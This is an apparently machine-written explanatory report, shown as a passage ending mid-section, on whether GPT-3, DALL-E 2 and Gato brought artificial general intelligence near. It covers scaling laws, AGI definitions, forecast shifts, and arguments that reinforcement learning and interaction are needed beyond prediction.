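# Whether foundation models like GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 put the world near artificial general intelligence

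## What GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 were, and what "near AGI" can mean

GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 are artificial intelligence (AI) models from OpenAI, an American laboratory. GPT-3, presented in 2020, writes text, and DALL-E 2, from 2022, draws pictures from written descriptions. Both worked well enough that some researchers thought the world was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Others replied that a system can produce good text and pictures without being able to pursue goals unaided. They argued that a model would also have to act in some environment and learn from the results to gain that ability. The disagreement depends partly on how the two models work and partly on what people mean by "AGI" and "near".

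### GPT-3: predicting the next word

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To write, the program picks a probable token, appends it and repeats the process with the longer text. It uses this same process to write poems, translate and do arithmetic.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, of which about 60 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22 per cent from a second collection of web pages, 16 per cent from two collections of books and 3 per cent from Wikipedia. The team had filtered the Common Crawl material from 45 terabytes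 down to 570 gigabytes. They also sampled the sources they rated highly more often relative to their size, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl material.

At each point in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself provides the correct answers and nobody has to label it. This stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no further training is called a base model. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper is a base model.

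GPT-3 could be used in a new way. Until then, fitting a language model to a task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, without changing the model's parameters. They called this few-shot learning. One of their tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. The prompt contains a finished example ("Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", a blank, an arrow, and "Bob"), followed by an unfinished one in which George buys "a ball, a glove, and a" blank, ending with an arrow. The finished example makes a single fitting word the likeliest continuation.

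With several such examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4 per cent of LAMBADA right, against 76.2 per cent with none and 68 per cent for the best earlier system. Part of the test had leaked into the training data, but accuracy on the clean part was within half a point of the whole. The same format lowered the smallest models' accuracy by almost 20 points. The ability to use examples so grew with size, which impressed people who already suspected that size was what mattered.

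Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 uses the examples to learn a new task or to recognise one from its training, and they thought the answer might differ from task to task. They also found its abilities uneven. Readers had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones, yet it contradicted itself over long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

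### DALL-E 2: from caption to picture

DALL-E 2 builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned from images paired with captions. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its description have similar embeddings. The image embedding keeps the picture's subject and style but drops much of the detail.

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, ran CLIP's image half backwards, and for that reason called their system unCLIP. A component named the prior reads the caption and produces an image embedding that could go with it. A second component, the decoder, turns this embedding into a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two further networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. If *y* is the caption, *z* the image embedding and *x* the picture,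 the chain reads

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

DALL-E 2 samples a plausible embedding for the caption, then samples a plausible picture for that embedding. Since both steps involve chance, one caption yields many different pictures.

The decoder is a diffusion model, as is the better of the two priors that the team tried. In training, a diffusion model receives data with random noise mixed in and learns to recover the original; in use, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The decoder had 3.5 billion parameters and the prior 1 billion, so the whole system was far smaller than GPT-3. Its generating parts learned from about 250 million captioned images. (These figures describe the models in the paper. OpenAI trained the public version for longer, on a larger and more carefully filtered set.)

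Human judges compared unCLIP's pictures with those of GLIDE, OpenAI's previous system. They preferred unCLIP's about half the time for realism, somewhat less than half the time for fidelity to the caption, and 70 per cent of the time for variety. The system still mixed up which colour belonged to which object.

### Why "foundation model"

Systems like GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 are usually called foundation models, a term from a 2021 Stanford report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, CLIP and the first DALL-E. DALL-E 2 came out a year later and fits the same definition.

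They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid the fact that these systems are unfinished, whereas a foundation is "itself incomplete" and meant to be built on. The same report also drew attention to few-shot learning, an ability that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Both sides of the later dispute could use the report. Those who thought AGI was near could argue that more unplanned abilities might appear as models grew, while those who disagreed could reply that the model was only a base and somebody still had to build the rest.

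### Reinforcement learning, and two different objectives

Critics' most common candidate for "the rest" was reinforcement learning (RL). For a program that plays a video game, the game is the environment, the screen it receives at each moment is an observation, the button it presses is an action, and the points it gains or loses are the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole game, usually with later rewards counting for less. RL means letting the program play and changing its policy to increase the return.

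Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, set out the mathematics of both kinds of training side by side. Pretraining a language model means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}-\log p(x_\ell\mid x_{<\ell})\Big]$$

Here *D* is the collection of recorded texts, *x* is one text of *L* tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token, given those before it. A token adds 0.7 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Minimizing the sum makes the recorded data as likely as possible under the model. DALL-E 2's prior is trained with a squared error instead of a logarithm, but its target also comes from recorded data, since it is the true embedding of an image in the training data.

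Reinforcement learning means maximising

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,\mathcal{M}\Big]$$

where π is the policy, *M* the environment, *r* the reward at step *t*, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.3.

The pretraining formula uses fixed data, so a bad guess incurs a penalty but doesn't change what the model sees next. The RL formula averages over what happens when the policy being trained acts in its environment. A bad move leads to a worse position, from which the policy has to choose again, so training covers the situations that the system's own mistakes create. The RL formula also includes a standard of success, while the pretraining objective measures only how well predictions match the record and gives a trivial word the same weight as a decisive one.

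The boundary between the two methods is less sharp than the formulas suggest. If the training data consists of an expert's actions, the likelihood objective also produces a policy. This is imitation learning, and it involves no trial and error. RL is slow when a system starts from nothing. Yang and colleagues cite seven days of computing on a graphics processor to master a single Atari game, even though the internet is full of articles and videos on how to play it. Combining the two methods was an obvious idea well before anyone knew how much it would achieve.

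### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an undated OpenAI web page, instead describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission on OpenAI's behalf but did not define AGI.

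Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. One axis is performance, meaning how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Standard to reach | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
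|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, Imagen, Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

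The grid thus places DALL-E 2 two levels above ChatGPT in performance, but not in the general column. It does not include GPT-3. Morris and colleagues call these placings approximate because no standard set of tasks existed to check them against. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They proposed five degrees of generality instead.

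Autonomy has a separate scale in this framework and does not affect a system's level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework for making this explicit. Suppose a system answers at the 90th percentile on nearly every intellectual task, provided that a person hands it each task in manageable pieces and checks the result. It could qualify as Expert AGI on the DeepMind grid, but it is not AGI under OpenAI's Charter. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Morris and colleagues put the Charter's threshold at level 4 of their scale. They put two researchers' 2023 claim that language models were already AGI at level 1.

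A definition of AGI that leaves out autonomy can still require some of it. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help. How much autonomy a system needs also depends on what counts as a task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is close, proposed five tests, including writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A single good answer isn't enough to pass either one. If "most cognitive tasks" includes projects that take a person weeks, a system has to work unaided for long stretches to score well.

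### Three senses of "near"

The meaning of "near" is also unsettled. Often it refers to time. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Its example of "close" is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Researchers may instead mean that few new ideas are needed and the remaining work is mostly engineering and funding. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and listed reinforcement learning, learning goals from people, and adding images as promising supplements.

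A third meaning is a small gap between models and people in measured ability. The size of that gap depends on which tests are chosen. GPT-3 looked close to people on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, where it scored 79.3 per cent and people scored 95.6. But it did little better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. There is still no agreed set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the DeepMind levels as a first step, finds that existing benchmarks miss much of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

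A system can be near AGI in one of these senses but not in another. A single missing idea may take six months to find or thirty years. A system may fall only a few points short on every test and still need a new method to close the gap. Someone who says that GPT-3 lacks reinforcement learning denies that scaling is sufficient, but could still expect AGI within a decade, because reinforcement learning was already a working method in 2020.

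### Independent competence, and the three positions

This report calls the ability in dispute "independent competence", a term that does not depend on anyone's definition of AGI. It means the ability to reach goals over many steps in an unfamiliar setting, noticing and correcting mistakes, without a person steering each step. It differs from autonomy in the sense of permission to act unsupervised, because a company may closely supervise a system that could manage alone, or leave unsupervised one that could not.

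The definition should include correcting mistakes because small error rates compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 times in 100, and never repairs an error, will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. A person who makes more mistakes but catches them will do better. GPT-3 could list sensible steps for finding a fault in a printer, but it could not try the first step, see that the light was still red and think again unless somebody typed the result back in. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for getting a printer to work.

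There are three positions on how a machine might gain this ability. The scaling position is that enlarging models, data and computation is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence, including independent competence. The combination position is that foundation models supply broad knowledge, but that independent competence requires combining them with reinforcement learning and interaction with an environment. The third position is that recorded text and images are the wrong starting point, and that a general intelligence has to be built around a model of how the world changes and responds to action.

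## The case that scaling had brought AGI near

Within months of GPT-3's release in May 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the fullest early case for the scaling position. It described two versions of the idea. In the strong version, once researchers have a network design that keeps improving as it grows, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear, because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, AGI still requires researchers to find the right algorithms one by one, and scale then makes each of them powerful.

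GPT-3 persuaded Gwern of the strong version of the scaling hypothesis. OpenAI had kept a simple design from 2018 and made it far larger. Gwern had thought further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, but at 175 billion, performance was still improving at the predicted rate.

### From predicting text to understanding it

Gwern's argument starts with what a model still has to predict after it has learned the easy patterns in text. He measured this remaining uncertainty in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model that has learned nothing about text needs 8 bits for each character. Once it learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At around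 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

Later gains in predicting text are small and hard to achieve. Suppose a text says that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that always chooses the right pronoun beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by an average of less than 0.02 bits per character. People's overall prediction error is about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that good models still fall short of people on matters such as cause and effect, which characters are already dead, and what each guest at a dinner party is scheming to get. On this argument, a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand these things.

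Gwern also explained why a network would learn a rule when it could memorise examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, so memorising works better early in training. But internet text contains far more sums than that, and eventually the general method predicts better. Gwern thought GPT-3's few-shot learning had arisen in the same way. Its training text contained so many slightly different tasks that a general way of picking up a task from its context worked better than a separate trick for each. OpenAI had not designed the model to do this, and Gwern expected more unplanned abilities to follow.

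Before GPT-3, he had not found this argument convincing. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but a real model might need more text than exists, or might use all its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 reassured him that progress was possible in practice, but he answered "I don't know" when he asked himself what a larger model would learn.

Predicting what people write is also different from getting things done. Gwern replied that text is full of people making plans and carrying them out, so a model that imitates it also learns to plan, and will act if someone connects it to a robot or a web browser. The combination position disagrees mainly about whether imitation is enough for this.

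### What larger models would cost, and what they would be part of

Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. He thought $10 million to $100 million would pay for a model with trillions of parameters, and that even a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would cost about a hundredth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. This was cheap for governments and large companies, so he saw lack of conviction as a bigger obstacle than lack of money.

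Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, he answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He thought engineers could plug large pretrained models into other systems to give those systems an understanding of the world. He borrowed an analogy from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled data is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

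In Gwern's sketch of the combined system, a reinforcement learning agent would learn and plan across thousands of tasks, including coding. At its core would be a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on video, images and robot data as well as text. An editor's note commenting "Roughly, yes" on this forecast was added to the essay in October 2025.

Gwern's disagreement with the combination position is therefore narrower than the word "scaling" suggests, because he also expected laboratories to add reinforcement learning. He thought that learning to predict produced most of a model's capability and that reinforcement learning was a modest addition, whereas the combination position holds that independent competence comes from reinforcement learning.

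### What the scaling law predicts

Gwern's confidence that larger models would keep improving rested on measurements from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each on text it had not seen. Loss is the average penalty per token in the pretraining formula given earlier, and a lower loss means better prediction. When neither data nor computation held the model back, the results fitted

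$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position, and *N<sub>c</sub>* is a constant of about 88 trillion. Because the exponent is small, progress is steady but expensive. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84. Take a model with a loss of 2.3, which means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10 per cent. A model ten times larger would have a loss of 1.93 and would typically give the correct token 14.5 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

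The formula predicts a loss about 30 per cent lower for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. Gwern put the fall at about half, but he had given GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in the larger unit that Kaplan and colleagues used. When both are converted to the same unit, his figures show a fall of about a quarter. The correction arguably helps his case, because it means that a smaller improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the model could do.

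The law let a laboratory estimate how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying to train it, but it didn't predict what the model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful language tasks. They suspected that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability, much as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't show which inventions are behind it. Planning might appear at the next size up, or it might depend on something that barely affects the average loss.

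The formula must also fail eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues extended their trends and found that two of them contradicted each other at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, one formula predicted a lower loss than the other allowed for the available data.

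They also had no theory of why the law holds. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear, and notes that in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised Kaplan's advice on how to divide computation between model size and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one range or set-up to another. The law was good evidence that a somewhat larger model would predict text somewhat better, but much weaker evidence about AGI.

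### Gato: one network, 604 tasks

In May 2022 DeepMind applied the training method behind language models to games and robot control. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same parameters, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The team kept it to 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 had, so that it could control the robot in real time.

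The team's main device was to turn everything into one stream of tokens:

- **Text** becomes word fragments numbered from 0 to 31,999, as in an ordinary language model.
- **Button presses** become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- **Continuous quantities**, such as the torque on a robot's joint, first go through a formula that squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. The program divides this range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 upwards. A torque that comes out at 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.
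- **Images** become a sequence of square patches, each 16 pixels wide.

To play a game, Gato receives the tokens for the current screen and predicts the tokens for an action one at a time. Software converts these back into a button press, the game moves on, and the new screen joins the sequence.

Gato had the same training objective as GPT-3, except that only text and actions counted towards the loss. It learned to predict what a recorded player did next, but not how the game would respond. Most of the recorded players were AI systems, each of which had learned its own environment by reinforcement learning. The team found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80 per cent of what the expert could achieve. Gato learned by imitation, since it received no rewards and tried no actions of its own during training.

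Gato showed that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but most of those skills came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that anyone who wants to train a Gato must first train all the reinforcement learning policies that supply its data. Someone with a new task could instead take the closest of those policies and train it further.

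Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each control task, with 0 for random play and 100 for the expert that supplied the data. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, though the agents it had copied still played better. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, so at this size, training on a broader range of tasks reduced Atari performance. The team expected a larger model to make up the difference, and when they compared three sizes, the larger models did better after the same amount of training.

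Results on unfamiliar tasks were mixed. The team held back four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped with two of them, balancing a pole and a robotic assembly task. In an apple-collecting game, data from similar games alone was enough. In a boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best. The result with the robot arm was more encouraging. Gato had been trained to stack only red blocks on blue ones, but after 500 demonstrations it put blue on green 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch.

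Gato could not learn a new task from its prompt without further training, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. In early tests, showing it a task this way did not significantly improve its performance. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few moments of a game, which Reed and colleagues identified as a limitation.

Later projects often started from a model already trained on a large amount of text and images. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains that training a general policy from scratch takes too much computation. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that even with this starting point, an agent trained only on demonstrations rarely coped well with mistakes.

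### "The Game is Over"

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, made the best-known claim about it in a thread on 14 May 2022 that opens, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to an opinion piece that compared Gato to a games console with 600 games on it. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces the thread.

De Freitas was more careful in the rest of the thread, where he listed what still had to be done: models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He added "on/offline", which probably refers to learning from live as well as recorded experience. He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. He called for research on them and gave the example of S4, a network design that handles long sequences. He thought "philosophy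 about symbols" was unnecessary, a reference to the view that neural networks need built-in symbolic reasoning.

So he claimed that AGI needed no change of paradigm, but he gave no date for its arrival. Marcus, who had long argued for such a change, disputed this position and called it "scaling-über-alles".

De Freitas's list makes "scale" a very broad category. Adding processors is scaling in the ordinary sense, and Kaplan's law roughly predicts how much it helps, but improving memory is a research problem, and no curve predicts when someone will solve it. If every unsolved problem counts as a scaling challenge, the claim that only scaling remains can't be refuted, but it also gives little idea of how much work is left.

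### How forecasts moved

Forecasters were changing their minds at about the same time. On the website Metaculus, volunteers estimate the dates and probabilities of future events, and the site publishes the median of their estimates. Two of its questions concern AGI. The weaker one requires a single system that can do several things, including the mathematics section of an American university entrance test and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger one adds robotic assembly, expertise in many fields and a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

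| Date of forecast | Median for the weaker question | Median for the stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| After GPT-4's release in March 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Leong (2022) reported the April figure in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* and attributed the fall to recent research papers. The October 2021 figure comes from a reader's comment on his post. The medians from about spring 2022 and from 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and those for February 2025 come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The latest pair comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions.

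In about a year, the weaker forecast moved just over 16 years closer and the stronger one about 26. Gato was directly relevant to the weaker question because it combined language and game playing in one system, which a laboratory might otherwise have had little reason to build.

There are several reasons to doubt that the fall measured progress. Readers of Leong's post noted that the number of forecasters had grown by a quarter in a month, so the median may have moved because new people joined rather than because anyone changed their mind. The same median had been 2032 in August 2020, before it moved out to 2047. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* placed the turning point around December 2021, before Gato, DALL-E 2 and the other models that might explain it. One of Leong's readers warned that a system could meet the weaker question's conditions without being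 able to automate all human work.

January 2026 has passed, and the weaker question is still open. Since 2023, its median forecast has moved more than two and a half years later, while the stronger question's has moved one year later. Forecasters have kept most of the change they made in 2022 and 2023, but the most optimistic medians from that period were too early.

### From breadth to nearness

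By the end of 2022, some people thought AGI had already arrived. The LessWrong post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* listed AI results on university entrance tests, programming, drawing, music and the board game Diplomacy. It proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a large laboratory can reach average human performance on a task with current methods if it invests enough. The post conceded that nobody could falsify this rule.

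In March 2023, Microsoft researchers made a similar argument from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Bubeck and colleagues examined GPT-4 across many subjects and found what The Decoder reported as a "glimpse of AGI". They also acknowledged gaps in its planning and memory. A 2026 commentary in *Nature* made the case again for newer models.

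In all these arguments, the evidence that AGI is close is the breadth of what AI can do. That evidence is strongest if "near" means that few new ideas are needed. Researchers used to build a separate system for almost every skill. When one objective and one type of network can produce translation, arithmetic and block stacking, it is harder to defend the view that each part of intelligence needs its own mechanism.

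One reply to the LessWrong post distinguished methods that can solve general problems from methods that can do so when a team of the world's best engineers spends months applying them. In the second case, much of the generality comes from the engineers. Gato is close to that case, since people had to arrange recordings of an expert for almost every control task. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, written in response to Gato, asked how many tasks a machine would need to perform before it counted as general, and whether anybody could list them. GPT-3 is better evidence of generality than Gato because a user could give it a new task in a few lines, although the task had to be one it could complete in text.

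Breadth is weaker evidence that models are close to people, because the tasks on the list are short. Captioning a photograph takes one response, and each of Gato's attempts at stacking blocks lasted 20 seconds. A system could do thousands of such tasks at an expert's level and still fail at a two-week project, where it has to remember what it tried on Monday and notice on Thursday that it was a mistake. Work of that kind would suffer most from the weaknesses that Bubeck and colleagues conceded.

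The breadth of a model's abilities does not show when AGI will arrive without knowing how fast the remaining abilities will come. Kaplan's law gives the rate at which prediction loss falls with scale, and Gwern estimated what scaling would cost. Neither could be used to predict how much longer a model with lower loss could work unaided.

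## The case that foundation models need reinforcement learning and interaction

According to the combination position, a language model can become much better at predicting text without becoming much better at working unaided, because pretraining never requires it to reach a goal. No founding text sets out the whole argument, but several researchers stated parts of it in 2020 and 2021, usually while arguing for something else.

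### The argument in steps

1. A model that predicts text holds a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it has no goals and no memory of past interactions, so it is not yet an agent. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, made this point about GPT-3 in the summer of its release.
2. Training produces the skills that a task demands, and few tasks demand general intelligence. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, called this the "hard paths hypothesis".
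3. A system comes to understand cause and effect by learning to control its environment in many different ways. This is the central claim of Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*.
4. In a rich enough environment, learning to maximise reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed this hypothesis in *Reward Is Enough*.
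5. A system that starts from nothing rarely stumbles on a reward, so it needs broad knowledge before it starts. Yang and colleagues argued that an agent learning on the internet needs a foundation model for this reason, since it gets useful feedback only if its first actions are sensible.

Therefore, to build a system with independent competence, developers need to further train a foundation model by reinforcement learning in environments where its actions have consequences.

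None of these researchers drew exactly this conclusion. Gao wanted to add goals without any further training. In his design, ordinary software gives the model a goal and prompts it to list possible actions and estimate how much reward each sequence of actions would bring. The software then searches the predicted futures for the best one. The model also writes a running summary of its situation as its memory, and turns each chosen action into code or key presses. Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting what would happen in the world. He said his largest assumption was that bigger models would be good enough.

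If that assumption holds, programmers can address a model's lack of goals in the software around it, and reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. But searching requires very accurate predictions, because a program that compares thousands of imagined plans will tend to pick those whose results the model overestimates. Gao also expected the model's forecasts to resemble those of an average person, which may not be good enough for a difficult project.

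Ngo's premise matters more to the conclusion because it explains why prediction might never produce the missing ability. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, Go or the video game StarCraft well, but each time researchers built a system that mastered the game and could do nothing else. Ngo thought that GPT-3's skill with language, arguably achieved without an ability to reason, was the same type of evidence as the victories of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, though "significantly weaker". He also acknowledged that GPT-3 had made him think the training environment mattered less than he had supposed.

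Two readers disagreed with Ngo's post. One wrote that researchers already had enough environments, because the lack of a simulator had never stopped anyone from mastering Go and many existing games remained unsolved. Ngo answered that better environments might still speed up progress, and that he was mainly talking about the coming decades. The other reader thought GPT-3 had the wrong architecture, and that a better network trained on the same text could become an AGI. Ngo accepted that future networks might reason in ways GPT-3 could not, but he expected them to be general learners whose skills would still depend mostly on what they had trained on.

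His examples also count against reinforcement learning, since AlphaGo's skill came partly from playing against itself for reward. A system rewarded in one narrow environment can develop an equally narrow skill. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he explained that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but needs something more when tasks last for weeks, environments vary widely or data is scarce. The case for reinforcement learning therefore depends on training in long, varied environments rather than adding a reward to any convenient task.

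*Reward Is Enough*, by Silver and his co-authors, proposes that maximising reward is sufficient to produce general intelligence. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to find them and language to anticipate mess from what people say. Even if this is right, there may be other ways to reach general intelligence. Whether foundation models *need* reinforcement learning depends on whether prediction falls short, and there are four technical reasons to think it does.

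### Copying good and bad moves alike

Suppose that chess players who reach a certain position find the winning move 30 per cent of the time. A model learns from records of their games and gives the winning move a probability *p*. Treating all the other moves as one alternative, its average loss in this position is

$$-0.3\ln p-0.7\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.3, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave the winning move a probability of 0.9 would play far better, but its loss would be 1.64. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for playing better than the people in its data. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a win, the average reward in this position is *p*, which is highest when the system always plays the winning move.

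A user can get better play from the same model by always taking the move it rates most probable. If 30 per cent of players find the winning move and the rest split evenly among seven others, this rule always picks the winning move. But if 45 per cent choose the same tempting but losing capture, the rule picks that instead. The user could also tell the model that a grandmaster is playing, so that it predicts a stronger player's moves. Both methods can beat the average player, but they depend on how often good moves appear in the recorded games, and neither tests whether a move wins.

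Developers can also use a score to choose what the model copies. Gato's developers did this by discarding episodes in which the expert performed poorly. In chess, developers could keep only the games that the player won, although some would still contain bad moves that an opponent failed to punish. Mixed-quality data therefore gives developers a reason to use some measure of success in training, but they can do that by scoring recordings, without letting the system act.

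### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver sees few examples of how to recover near the kerb, because the driver almost never leaves the middle of the lane. If the program steers slightly wrong and the car moves towards the kerb, the program is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the data. Testing the program on held-out recordings won't reveal this problem, because the car in them is always where the careful driver put it.

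Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the program makes a mistake in a situation the expert would normally meet, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. If a bad step costs at most 1, imitation adds at most

$$\varepsilon T^2$$

to the expert's total cost. With ε at 0.01 and *T* at 100, the bound is 100. As the whole task has only 100 steps, the program could fail at essentially every one without breaking the bound. With interactive correction, which lets the program practise and learn from its own mistakes, the added cost can instead grow in proportion to ε*T*, which here is 1.

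The figure of 100 is a worst case, but the length of the task matters a lot even when the damage is smaller. Suppose that the program errs once in every 100 steps on average and stays off course after its first error. On average, it will spend about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task, so a task ten times longer does about 70 times the damage. A program that recovered at once would lose an average of 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

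The best-known method of interactive correction is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presented it as a response to these compounding errors. In the driving example, the program drives while an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds those answers to the training data, trains the program again and repeats. The data then includes situations where the car is near the kerb, along with how the expert would steer back to the middle.

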